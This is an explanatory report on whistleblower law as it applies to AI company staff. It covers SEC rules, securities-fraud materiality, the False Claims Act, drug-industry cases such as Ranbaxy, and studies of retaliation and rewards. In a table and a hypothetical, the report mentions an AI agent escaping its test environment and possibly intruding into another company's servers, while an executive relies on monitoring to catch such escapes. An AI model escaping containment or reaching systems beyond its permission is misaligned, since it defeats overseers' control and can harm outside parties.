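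The SEC first applied the rule to such an agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had asked witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement before their interviews. The statement warned that they could face discipline, including dismissal, if they discussed the matter with outsiders without permission from KBR's legal department. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had kept from reporting, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. It still found a violation, because the wording alone could deter people from reporting. KBR paid a $130,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and added a sentence to the statement telling staff that they could report to the government without asking first.

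The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its severance agreements. Monolith let departing employees report to the government but made them give up any reward for doing so. The 2024 whistleblower complaint about OpenAI's exit papers contained a similar accusation.

Both fines were small, and the money went to the government. An employee who lost her job under such an agreement would need her own retaliation claim. But the rule applies before anyone has spoken, which is when most confidentiality agreements have their effect, and the SEC can enforce it even if no whistleblower has lost her job. The rule doesn't protect someone who shares the same information with a journalist or an outside evaluator.

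### What a stock listing changes for AI staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, so section 806 now protects its staff. It protects them even if they have told only a manager, which would not be enough under Dodd-Frank. Employees of Meta and Google DeepMind have had the same protection for years, because Meta and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are listed. Section 806 should also cover xAI's staff if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts, as a parent company normally does with a business it controls.

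Devin Kim could not have used the law because xAI and SpaceX were both private when he lost his job in September 2025. An xAI engineer dismissed today after similar complaints might have a claim, but only if she had reported fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules.

Dodd-Frank covers staff at private AI companies. Private companies also commit securities fraud if they lie to people who buy their shares, and the SEC brought such a case against the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018. An employee of a private AI company who told the SEC that executives had lied during a funding round would have protection and might earn an award. If she told only her manager, neither federal law would help her.

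A stock market listing also gives employees more company statements to check. A listed company has to publish a prospectus and annual and quarterly reports, and promptly disclose certain major events. A researcher can compare what the company tells investors in these documents about testing, security and incidents with what she sees at work.

But a listing makes it harder for her to protect her own savings. If her test result would move the share price, selling her shares before the result is public could be insider trading, so she may have to keep them while she speaks out.

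### Which safety concerns could count

Securities law protects investors from deception, but it does not generally forbid a company from taking risks with other people's safety if the company describes those risks honestly. The answers in the table are judgements, because courts have decided few cases about AI safety.

| What a researcher reports | Could it count as misleading investors? |
|---|---|
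| The prospectus promises certain tests before every launch, and the company has skipped them | Probably, if the tests matter to the company's value |
| The annual report describes an escape by an AI agent as something that might happen, after one has happened | Quite possibly |
| The company has kept quiet about a bad test result | Only if its silence makes another statement misleading or breaks a disclosure rule |
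| Executives say that they "take safety seriously" but have cut the safety team | Probably not, because the statement is too vague |
| The company warns investors that a model could cause a catastrophe, and then releases it | No, if the warning is accurate and complete |

The second row resembles a case against Alphabet. Google had discovered a software fault that exposed private data from its social network, Google+. In later reports to investors, Alphabet still described such problems as risks that might arise. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California held that investors could sue, because warning of a possible harm can mislead people if the harm has already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

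In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not commit this kind of fraud by leaving something out unless the omission makes one of its actual statements misleading. An AI company therefore takes less legal risk by saying nothing about its tests than by boasting about them, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. However, SEC rules require listed companies to describe their main risks, and section 806 covers reports that a company has broken those rules.

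A false statement also has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The escape the hypothetical researcher discovered happened on isolated computers and harmed nobody, so a court might decide that investors would not care. An intrusion into another company's servers would be easier to call material, because it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Section 806 protects a researcher who is wrong about materiality if her belief was reasonable.

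Suppose the hypothetical researcher's company is publicly listed and its prospectus says that it follows its published safety framework before each launch. She could strengthen her memo by adding that this launch will depart from the framework and make the statement to investors false. The same addition would help her under SB 53.

She would still have trouble if the framework leaves the decision to executives. The executive who overruled her believes that monitoring will catch any escape, and the company has not deceived investors merely because one of its researchers disagrees. It might have deceived them if it had told them that its safety staff supported the launch.

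She would be less likely to receive an award. If her memo persuaded the company to delay the launch or correct its prospectus, she might prevent an accident, but there would probably be no penalty for her to share. The SEC rewards people for helping it punish a violation, so the most useful safety warnings, the ones that work early, would usually earn no award.

### Weak tips and internal channels

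Critics of rewards say that the chance of a fortune attracts bad tips. The SEC's figures give them some support, since two people sent thousands of messages that the regulator has to sort through to find the few that matter. The programme's defenders can answer that a weak tip earns nothing. The SEC can also permanently bar people who make three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. But that power does little about people who send bad tips without applying for an award.

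Another worry is that an employee might let a fraud grow, because a bigger penalty would bring her a bigger award. The SEC tries to prevent this by paying less to people who delay without a good reason. An employee who waits also risks a colleague reporting first.

Employers' strongest objection has been that rewards draw staff away from internal channels. When the SEC was writing its rules, many companies asked it to make employees report internally before they could claim an award. The SEC refused, since some employees would have had to report a fraud to the people committing it, but it did add incentives to report internally. An employee who uses the internal system may get a larger award, and if she then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her as having reported on the day she told her company.

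These incentives help only people who eventually go to the SEC. A woman known in court papers as Jane Doe complained to her employer, which passed her allegations to the government. The SEC investigated and collected a penalty from the company. Doe then sent her information to the SEC for the first time and asked for an award, arguing that her complaint had led to the investigation. The SEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in May 2026. The court accepted that the SEC did not have to exempt her from the 120-day rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026).

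Doe reported internally, as employers say they want, and her company acted on her report. Her case gives other employees a good reason to report to the SEC as well. Together with the *Digital Realty* ruling, it suggests that the critics are partly right that the law pushes employees toward the SEC. Congress could reduce that pressure by protecting internal reports under Dodd-Frank and letting people like Doe receive a share of the penalty.

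Going to the press before the SEC is also risky. In September 2026 the same court ruled against a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but approached the SEC only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. An AI researcher who wants both public attention and a chance of an award should therefore see a lawyer and file with the SEC before calling a reporter.

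## How does the drug industry protect those who report?

No federal law like AIR21 protects American drug company employees who report an unsafe medicine. They rely mainly on the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly cheat the federal government out of money. The Act lets a private person bring a qui tam suit, suing on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Someone whose employer punishes them for trying to stop the fraud can also sue separately for retaliation.

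### How a qui tam suit works

Suppose a chemist finds that her company has invented test results for a heart medicine. Her lawyer files a complaint in federal court and gives the Justice Department substantially all her important evidence. Under the Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, the complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days while the government investigates, so neither the company nor the public knows about it. A judge can extend the seal for good cause.

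The chemist has a reason to file quickly, because once anyone files, only the government can bring another suit based on the same facts. If the press has already exposed the fraud, a court will normally dismiss her suit unless she is an "original source" with information of her own.

The government then decides whether to take over the case. If it does, it can settle or drop the case over the whistleblower's objections, after a hearing. If it declines, she can continue alone, which someone seeking an SEC award cannot do.

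A company that loses the case pays three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money if the government took over the case, and 25% to 30% if it did not. If the heart medicine cost the government $20 million, the company would owe $60 million before penalties, and the chemist would get between $9 million and $15 million if the government took over. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a person convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing.

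Contractors and agents can bring the same retaliation claim as employees. The law protects lawful steps towards a suit and "other efforts to stop" a violation, so a complaint to her manager may be enough, although it would not be under Dodd-Frank. She has three years to sue, and she can recover her job, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm and her legal costs. But she must show that the company punished her "because of" what she did, which is harder than meeting the contributing-factor test. If she told her manager only that the medicine was dangerous, the company could also argue that she was not trying to stop a fraud on the government.

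### Why public money matters

The Act covers a dangerous drug only when someone bills the government for it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for many American prescriptions, so a company that lies about a drug's quality usually takes public money for it. If only private insurers and patients had paid, nobody could bring a qui tam suit under the Act, however dangerous the drug was.

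The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of that record total, and that whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, also a record. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen, which had appealed. Without it, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

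The Janssen judgment also shows how quickly penalties add up. A jury found that the company caused nearly 160,000 false claims by unlawfully promoting two HIV drugs. The judge ordered $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The penalties are about $8,000 per claim and more than ten times the government's loss of $120 million.

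An AI company could face such a suit if it won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests, but the Act would not cover the same lie told only to private customers.

### The challenge to qui tam suits

Defendants argue that the Constitution does not let a private person enforce the law for the government. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, holding that whistleblowers who bring these suits act as officers of the United States but are not appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

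On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously threw out that ruling. The court reasoned that a whistleblower is not an officer because she holds no "continuing" position, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected such challenges.

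The Eleventh Circuit sent two further constitutional arguments against these suits back to the trial judge, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. They rest on the clauses that give executive power to the president and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Defendants say a private person who sues in the government's name takes some of that power from the president. Supporters can answer that the government may take over, settle or drop any such suit.

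Janssen raised all three arguments before the Third Circuit in March, according to Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Considers Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that this case and another in the Fifth Circuit were still pending in September. The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide, and three justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have already expressed concerns, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

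Even if the Court struck down qui tam suits, a dismissed worker's retaliation claim would probably survive, because she brings it on her own behalf. But she would lose the prospect of a reward, and the government would have to bring every fraud case itself.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Thakur, an American-trained engineer, managed research information at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker. In August 2004 his boss, Rajinder Kumar, learned that a laboratory Ranbaxy had hired to test its AIDS medicines appeared to have made up results. Patients' readings that should have differed were identical. Kumar asked Thakur to check the company's data for every drug and market, according to *Dirty medicine*, Eban's (2013) investigation for Fortune.

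Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare Ranbaxy's records with what the company had told regulators. Within ten days they had found fraud in several markets. Of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. Staff also described a forged procedure document that colleagues had left in a steam room overnight to make it look old.

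Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board late that year. He said in his slides that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had some fabricated data, and he proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and telling regulators. He resigned within two days, saying that neither the board nor the chief executive had supported him. Company directors have denied that the board meeting Thakur described to American authorities took place, according to Dey's (2013) interview with Thakur, *Meet the man who exposed Ranbaxy's fraud*.

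Internal auditors then spent ten weeks in Thakur's department, and the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. He says its IT staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

That August, Thakur wrote to regulators under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, and reluctantly agreed to a conference call. Ten days after the call, the FDA approved another of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Officials told him that only proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

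The FDA did find him credible. Its inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing wrong, but when they returned in February 2006, they knew from his information where to look. They found that staff routinely threw away raw data, that nobody had investigated patients' complaints, and that refrigerators for testing how drugs age held samples with no record of what they were. They found this even though the FDA had given Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was usual for foreign inspections.

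Thakur worked with the FDA for nearly two years without a lawyer. He told Dey he had not known the False Claims Act existed. He filed his suit in 2007, and it stayed sealed until May 2013, when Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony counts and agreed to pay $500 million. The criminal part was $150 million and the civil part was $350 million, of which the federal government received $231.8 million and the states received the rest, according to the law firm Skadden (2013).

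Thakur's share was about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's civil recovery. His lawyers, Stein Mitchell, said he would also receive 21% of the participating states' recoveries. That could have added as much as $25 million, though other accounts mention only the $48.6 million. Prosecutors charged no Ranbaxy executives.

The seal hid Thakur's name while he feared for his family, who were still in India, but it also hid his allegations from patients. The FDA did not block imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs until September 2008, three years after he first wrote, and it had approved 11 of them in the meantime. It did not recall those drugs from American pharmacies. The agency told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had.

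American law also punished only part of the fraud. Ranbaxy treated patients in poorer countries worst, but the False Claims Act does not cover useless pills that a Brazilian clinic bought with Brazilian money.

### What 26 whistleblowers went through

Thakur was unusually well paid for what he did. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) gives a better idea of the usual experience. It draws on interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 federal qui tam cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. Of those interviewed, 22 had worked for the company they reported.

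Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. Twelve said that managers had dismissed their complaints and told them to follow instructions. Only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. Others sued after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after relatives and friends encouraged them to.

All 26 said the money had not motivated them. Some gave more than one reason for reporting; eleven spoke of integrity, seven of public safety or concern for others, seven of justice, and five of fear that they would be blamed when the fraud came out. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom tell an interviewer they did it for the money, but Thakur's two years of unpaid help are stronger evidence of other motives.

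Eighteen insiders said their company had pressured them. Five lost their jobs, and five said their company had interfered with their chances of getting another job. Some employers were less direct, giving a salesperson a worse territory and then complaining about the sales. At least eight insiders described financial ruin. One lost two houses, his cars and his pension savings. Thirteen of the whistleblowers reported illnesses they blamed on stress, and six reported divorce or serious family conflict. The four outsiders reported none of these problems.

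The cases took an average of almost five years from filing to closure. After tax and lawyers' fees, the whistleblowers received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most of them thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers, and only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. Yet 22 of the 26 whistleblowers felt they had done something important.

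The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) dismissed the study by Kesselheim and colleagues as a summary of conversations with 26 people. The researchers did not check these accounts with the employers, which is a fair objection. But the study covered only cases that ended in a payment, and people whose cases failed probably fared worse.

The secrecy of a sealed complaint did little to protect many of the insiders, because they had already complained internally and were the obvious suspects once investigators arrived.

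Most of the 17 cases under the Act were about inflated prices, kickbacks to doctors or marketing for unapproved uses. The study's summary mentions hidden or false information about safety in only four.

### Reports that companies have to make

Drug regulators get most of their information without relying on whistleblowers. American law requires a company to tell the FDA within 15 days of learning that a patient taking its drug has suffered a serious and unexpected harm, even if the company doubts that the drug was the cause. During a clinical trial, the company has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

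For a drug already on sale, this takes the decision to report away from the people with the most to lose. An employee who forwards a report of liver failure is doing routine work and isn't accusing anyone, and her manager can't overrule her even if he thinks the patient was already ill. The FDA can then compare reports from many hospitals, which no single employee could do.

Companies must also send the agency a "field alert" within three working days of learning that a batch on sale has failed its specifications or become contaminated. Since 2007, federal law has required them to register most drug trials, other than the earliest safety trials, on a public website and later post the results. Registration makes a bad result harder to hide, because outsiders can see that the trial took place and ask what happened.

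These duties still depend on people inside the company to carry them out. Ranbaxy had no working patient-safety department until 2005, and patients' complaints piled up unread in boxes. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in 2009 that the agency depended on companies' data "to be truthful".

A duty to report helps a whistleblower even when her company ignores it, because she can point to a broken rule. The offences Ranbaxy admitted included filing field alerts late, according to RAPS, an association for drug regulation professionals.

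Inspections are meant to catch companies that lie, but the FDA does too few of them. In 2009, regulators inspected 40% of domestic drug factories but only 11% of foreign ones. Citing government auditors, Thakur (2026) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur* that the agency had missed its domestic and foreign inspection targets every year since 2018. He said that recent warning letters to Indian manufacturers described much the same problems he had found at Ranbaxy.

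The FDA does not always act on what its inspectors find. ProPublica reported that the agency had exempted some drugs from import bans on their factories to prevent shortages. The companies had to run extra tests under outside supervision. Thakur told the senators that ProPublica had found more than 600 later complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. These included reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, though a complaint does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

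### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

University researchers test many drugs. The drug company does not employ them, but it can still control what they say if it pays for the study and writes the contract.

Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a pill that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. The Canadian company Apotex helped pay for the work. A contract she signed in 1993 forbade her to disclose results without Apotex's consent until a year after the trial ended.

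In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. When she prepared to do so, Apotex ended the trials in Toronto and warned her of legal action if she revealed her concerns. She told the patients anyway. She later came to believe the drug could also scar the liver, and she published both findings in 1998.

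Olivieri's employers gave her little help against these threats. The University of Toronto was negotiating a large donation from Apotex, and the university's president lobbied the Canadian government for the company over drug patents, then later apologised for doing so. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders, but it backed down within weeks after other scientists intervened.

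A review the hospital commissioned in 1998 criticised her for not reporting the liver risk promptly to the ethics board. In 2001 an independent inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers rejected that criticism, and Ontario's medical regulator cleared her of misconduct.

People still disagree about the drug. Other researchers did not find the liver damage Olivieri described. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and the FDA approved it in 2011, both for patients whom other treatments did not suit. But even if Olivieri was wrong about the drug, she was right to warn her patients, because she had evidence of a risk to them. A reasonable-belief standard would protect such a warning.

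### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid medicine, agreed to pay Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare the drug with three cheaper versions. The company presumably expected Synthroid to work best. By the end of 1990 she had found that all four worked equally well, a result that threatened the company's sales.

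Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, said that her study was badly flawed and complained to the university. The university looked into the complaints and found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted her paper and planned to publish it in January 1995.

Dong's contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent, and Boots threatened to enforce it. The university's lawyers told her that she would have to defend herself if the company sued, and she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Scientists at Boots then published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion.

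The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in 1996. The company that had since bought Synthroid dropped its objections after pressure from the FDA, and *JAMA* published Dong's paper in April 1997, more than six years after she finished the study. She and her colleagues estimated that patients and insurers could save $356 million a year by switching to the other versions.

Neither woman's case would have fitted the False Claims Act well, because neither was accusing a company of cheating a government. Olivieri had made a medical judgement, and Dong had found that a drug was overpriced. They needed the right to publish, and someone to pay for a lawyer when the company threatened to sue.

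### Rules on the right to publish

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted a joint policy against contracts that let a sponsor suppress results or stop researchers from warning patients about risks. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced they would not consider a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could block publication. From 2005 they also refused trials that were not registered before patients enrolled.

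The editors had power over drug companies because doctors are more likely to prescribe a drug after reading about it in a respected journal. They have much less power over a company that would rather publish nothing, which is why the legal duty to post trial results matters. Their rule also does little for a company's own scientists, whose employer still decides what they may publish.

A university's policy helps only if the university enforces it. The University of California already had a rule against clauses like the one in Dong's contract when she signed it in 1987. The administration should have refused the contract. When Boots invoked the clause seven years later, the university left her to face the company alone.

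## Do whistleblower protections work?

Whistleblower laws are meant to stop employers from retaliating, compensate people who suffer retaliation anyway, and bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. The best evidence is on whether they bring out information, and it supports rewards more than bans on retaliation. Workers who file retaliation complaints rarely win a ruling, though about a quarter reach a settlement. It is much harder to find out whether the laws prevent retaliation.

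### Do they prevent retaliation?

A widely cited figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), who studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

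*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) noted that this percentage is based on only 17 people. The paper examined court documents for a much larger group, employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. More than a third of these employees said their company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment and about 10% reported threats. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation by the company.

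Like the famous cases that Beri and Baker collected, these lawsuits and scandals don't show how often whistleblowers in general face retaliation. The court documents also give only the employee's side, and an employee who alleges retaliation may have a second claim for money.

The figures also don't measure what the law achieved. The False Claims Act already banned retaliation when these employees sued, so a ban clearly doesn't stop every employer, but it might stop some. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss an engineer who has reported a fault, and the company's lawyer talks him out of it by describing the statute. Nobody files a complaint, and the engineer may never learn that she nearly lost her job. Enron asked its lawyers about the risk of dismissing an employee in this position after Sherron Watkins' warning, so at least some companies check the law before they act.

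Counting complaints does not show whether whistleblower protections work. A fall in complaints after a new law would be as hard to interpret as a fall in aviation safety reports, and a rise may mean only that more workers have heard of the law.

### Do they compensate people who suffer it?

Few employees won rulings under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections in the law's early years, although scholars praised the protections as among the strongest in the world. Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 labour department decisions from that period in the law review article *Unfulfilled Expectations*. OSHA, which investigates these complaints first, ruled on 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. The department's judges ruled on 93 cases and found for the employee in six. By mid-2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for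 Public Integrity (2010).

Moberly's reading of the decisions suggests that many workers lost because their claims failed a legal requirement, although employers' lawyers said the claims were weak. In about two-thirds of the cases it rejected, OSHA dismissed the claim on such grounds without deciding whether the company had punished the employee for reporting. Many employees had filed too late. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. Judges also rejected claims from employees of private subsidiaries and from people who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders.

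Congress has since eased the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on deadlines and subsidiaries, but the 90-day limit remains in AIR21 and in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

OSHA also seems to have been too strict about proof. When it considered whether a report had contributed to the punishment, employees won 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before the judges. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the contributing-factor test. The judges' figure covers only about nine cases, and employees with weaker claims may have given up before reaching a judge. But the Labor Department's inspector general later found that about 80% of whistleblower investigations in a year-long audit period ending in October 2009 fell short on at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

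Weak claims and weak enforcement can both contribute to a low success rate. Moberly warned that the rate can't show whether employees were filing good claims or bad ones.

More recent figures look no better for workers who want a ruling. The table totals OSHA's published results from October 2017 to September 2023.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 (aviation) | All the laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
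| OSHA upheld the complaint | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 203 (1%) |
| The worker and employer settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| The worker withdrew it | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| The worker moved it to federal court | 89 (11%) | 0 | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 | 19,003 |

In the last of those years, OSHA upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints. In March 2026, its entry in the federal data catalogue still pointed to that year's results.

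The top row understates how many workers eventually win, because it leaves out those who lost at OSHA and then won before a judge, or who won in federal court. It also leaves out settlements, which are far more common than rulings for the worker. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or it may pay a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill. The settlement amounts would help to distinguish these cases, but they are usually secret, and the table does not include them. Moberly asked the labour department for the amounts but had not received them by the time he published.

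OSHA's staff for investigating whistleblower complaints fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. New complaints rose slightly over the same period, from 3,243 to 3,352, so the number per staff member went from about 22 to 29. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would move most of this work to an Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the labour department. Conn Maciel Carey expects 38 of the 114 staff to move with it and handle complaints under every law except the main workplace safety act. Complaints under a new AI law would probably go to the same office.

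### Do rewards make up for the losses?

A whistleblower who never wins a retaliation claim may still receive a reward. To find out whether rewards cover whistleblowers' usual losses, Dey and colleagues searched public records for up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. They compared each with someone of the same gender and a similar age who had held a similar job at the same company.

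The whistleblowers' incomes appeared to be 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, one, five and ten years after they sued. At first they were also more likely to have court judgments or other legal claims against them for debt. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and their divorce rate was not meaningfully different. Dey and colleagues estimated that a whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

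These findings are more hopeful than those from Kesselheim and colleagues' interviews with drug industry whistleblowers. Dey and colleagues had a comparison group, which matters because some people divorce or fall into debt whether or not they report a fraud. But the public records they used omit much of what people tell an interviewer, including illness caused by stress.

The income figure is also indirect. Dey and colleagues could not see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half her pay but stayed in her house would show no loss. The $140,000 is an average of a few very large rewards and many of zero, since fewer than 30% of the suits settled.

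They also looked up the careers of 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people found new work within about a year. For 52%, the next job was at least as good as the old one, and for 10% it was worse. Another 21% became self-employed, which could be a choice or a last resort. People whose careers have gone badly may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, so the true results may be worse.

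None of this transfers easily to AI. Most employees in these suits held ordinary, non-managerial jobs, and $140,000 was about three years' pay for them. That is less than 3% of the $5.4 million the hypothetical AI researcher could lose in the worst case.

### Do they bring out hidden information?

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the press each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because journalists who seem to have discovered a fraud may have had a secret tip from an insider. Dyck and colleagues also credited only whoever started the chain of events, so they attributed Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president.

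"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. People who report health care fraud are unusually likely to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act. Three of the reward cases in the sample had settled, and the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Something else about health care could explain the difference, and Dyck and colleagues tested two possibilities. Employees were not significantly more likely to expose fraud in regulated industries generally. They did expose more fraud at companies with fewer layers of management, but the health care effect remained after controlling for this. Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits than other industries, which counts against the idea that rewards mainly attract false accusations. However,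 the False Claims Act offers both rewards and protection from retaliation, so comparing industries cannot fully separate their effects.

Dyck and colleagues also compared frauds that came to light before and after the reforms of 2002. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's share from 5% to 10%. They found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's new protection for employees had any effect. But their data ended in 2004, when the law was two years old and workers were losing nearly every claim, so employees may have had little reason to trust it yet.

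Dey and colleagues found a better way to isolate the effect of money. They used 5,138 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012, and three federal appeals court rulings that made such suits more profitable in some parts of the country. One ruling, in 2002, let whistleblowers seek more in damages than they had originally claimed. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in its own region, so they could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere over the same years. The rulings raised the likely reward without changing the ban on retaliation.

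After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The number of suits in other courts did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers were not simply moving their cases to friendlier courts.

At least some of the additional suits seem to have had merit. The share of suits that settled rose by 3%, whereas adding only meritless suits would have lowered it. The share that the Justice Department chose to join rose by 3.2%. The department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which Dey and colleagues took as a sign that the information was worth pursuing.

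The settlement figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rulings also changed how much companies could lose. A company facing larger damages may settle a doubtful case it would once have fought. This objection applies less to the Justice Department's decisions, though the department also had more money to gain. In an earlier draft of the research, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) were more worried about quality, since only 30% of suits settled and only half of whistleblowers had told their company first. By 2021 they had concluded that higher rewards did not make either problem worse.

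### What 30 famous cases suggest for AI

None of these studies was about AI. Beri and Baker aimed to advise governments that might create an AI whistleblower office, a central body that would receive and investigate tips about violations of AI rules and reward or protect the people who sent them.

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. John Barnett, the Boeing quality manager, is among them. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details. They left a detail blank if they were unsure of it, which is why many of their results are ranges.

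At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but many also had other motives. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% hoped for some financial gain. Whistleblowers and journalists both have reasons to exaggerate noble motives, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for this. A report from someone with a grudge can still be true, so an office that turned away everyone with a grudge would lose useful information.

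Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were later identified. Beri and Baker think the low number mostly reflects how they chose the cases, since an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous. They also suspect that stress led some people to neglect their own safety.

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment, which 27% to 37% suffered, and unfair dismissal, which 20% to 30% suffered. At least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of roughly half and helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

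Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43% of the whistleblowers before they reported. Social pressure affected at least 47%, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A ban on retaliation does little to address social pressure or this doubt. Someone who expects a regulator to ignore her has a good reason to stay quiet even if her job is safe.

Beri and Baker made ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the laws behind it:

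1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, as the SEC does.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong computer security.
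7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example through public endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service to guide people through the process and help them judge whether they have reasonable cause to report.

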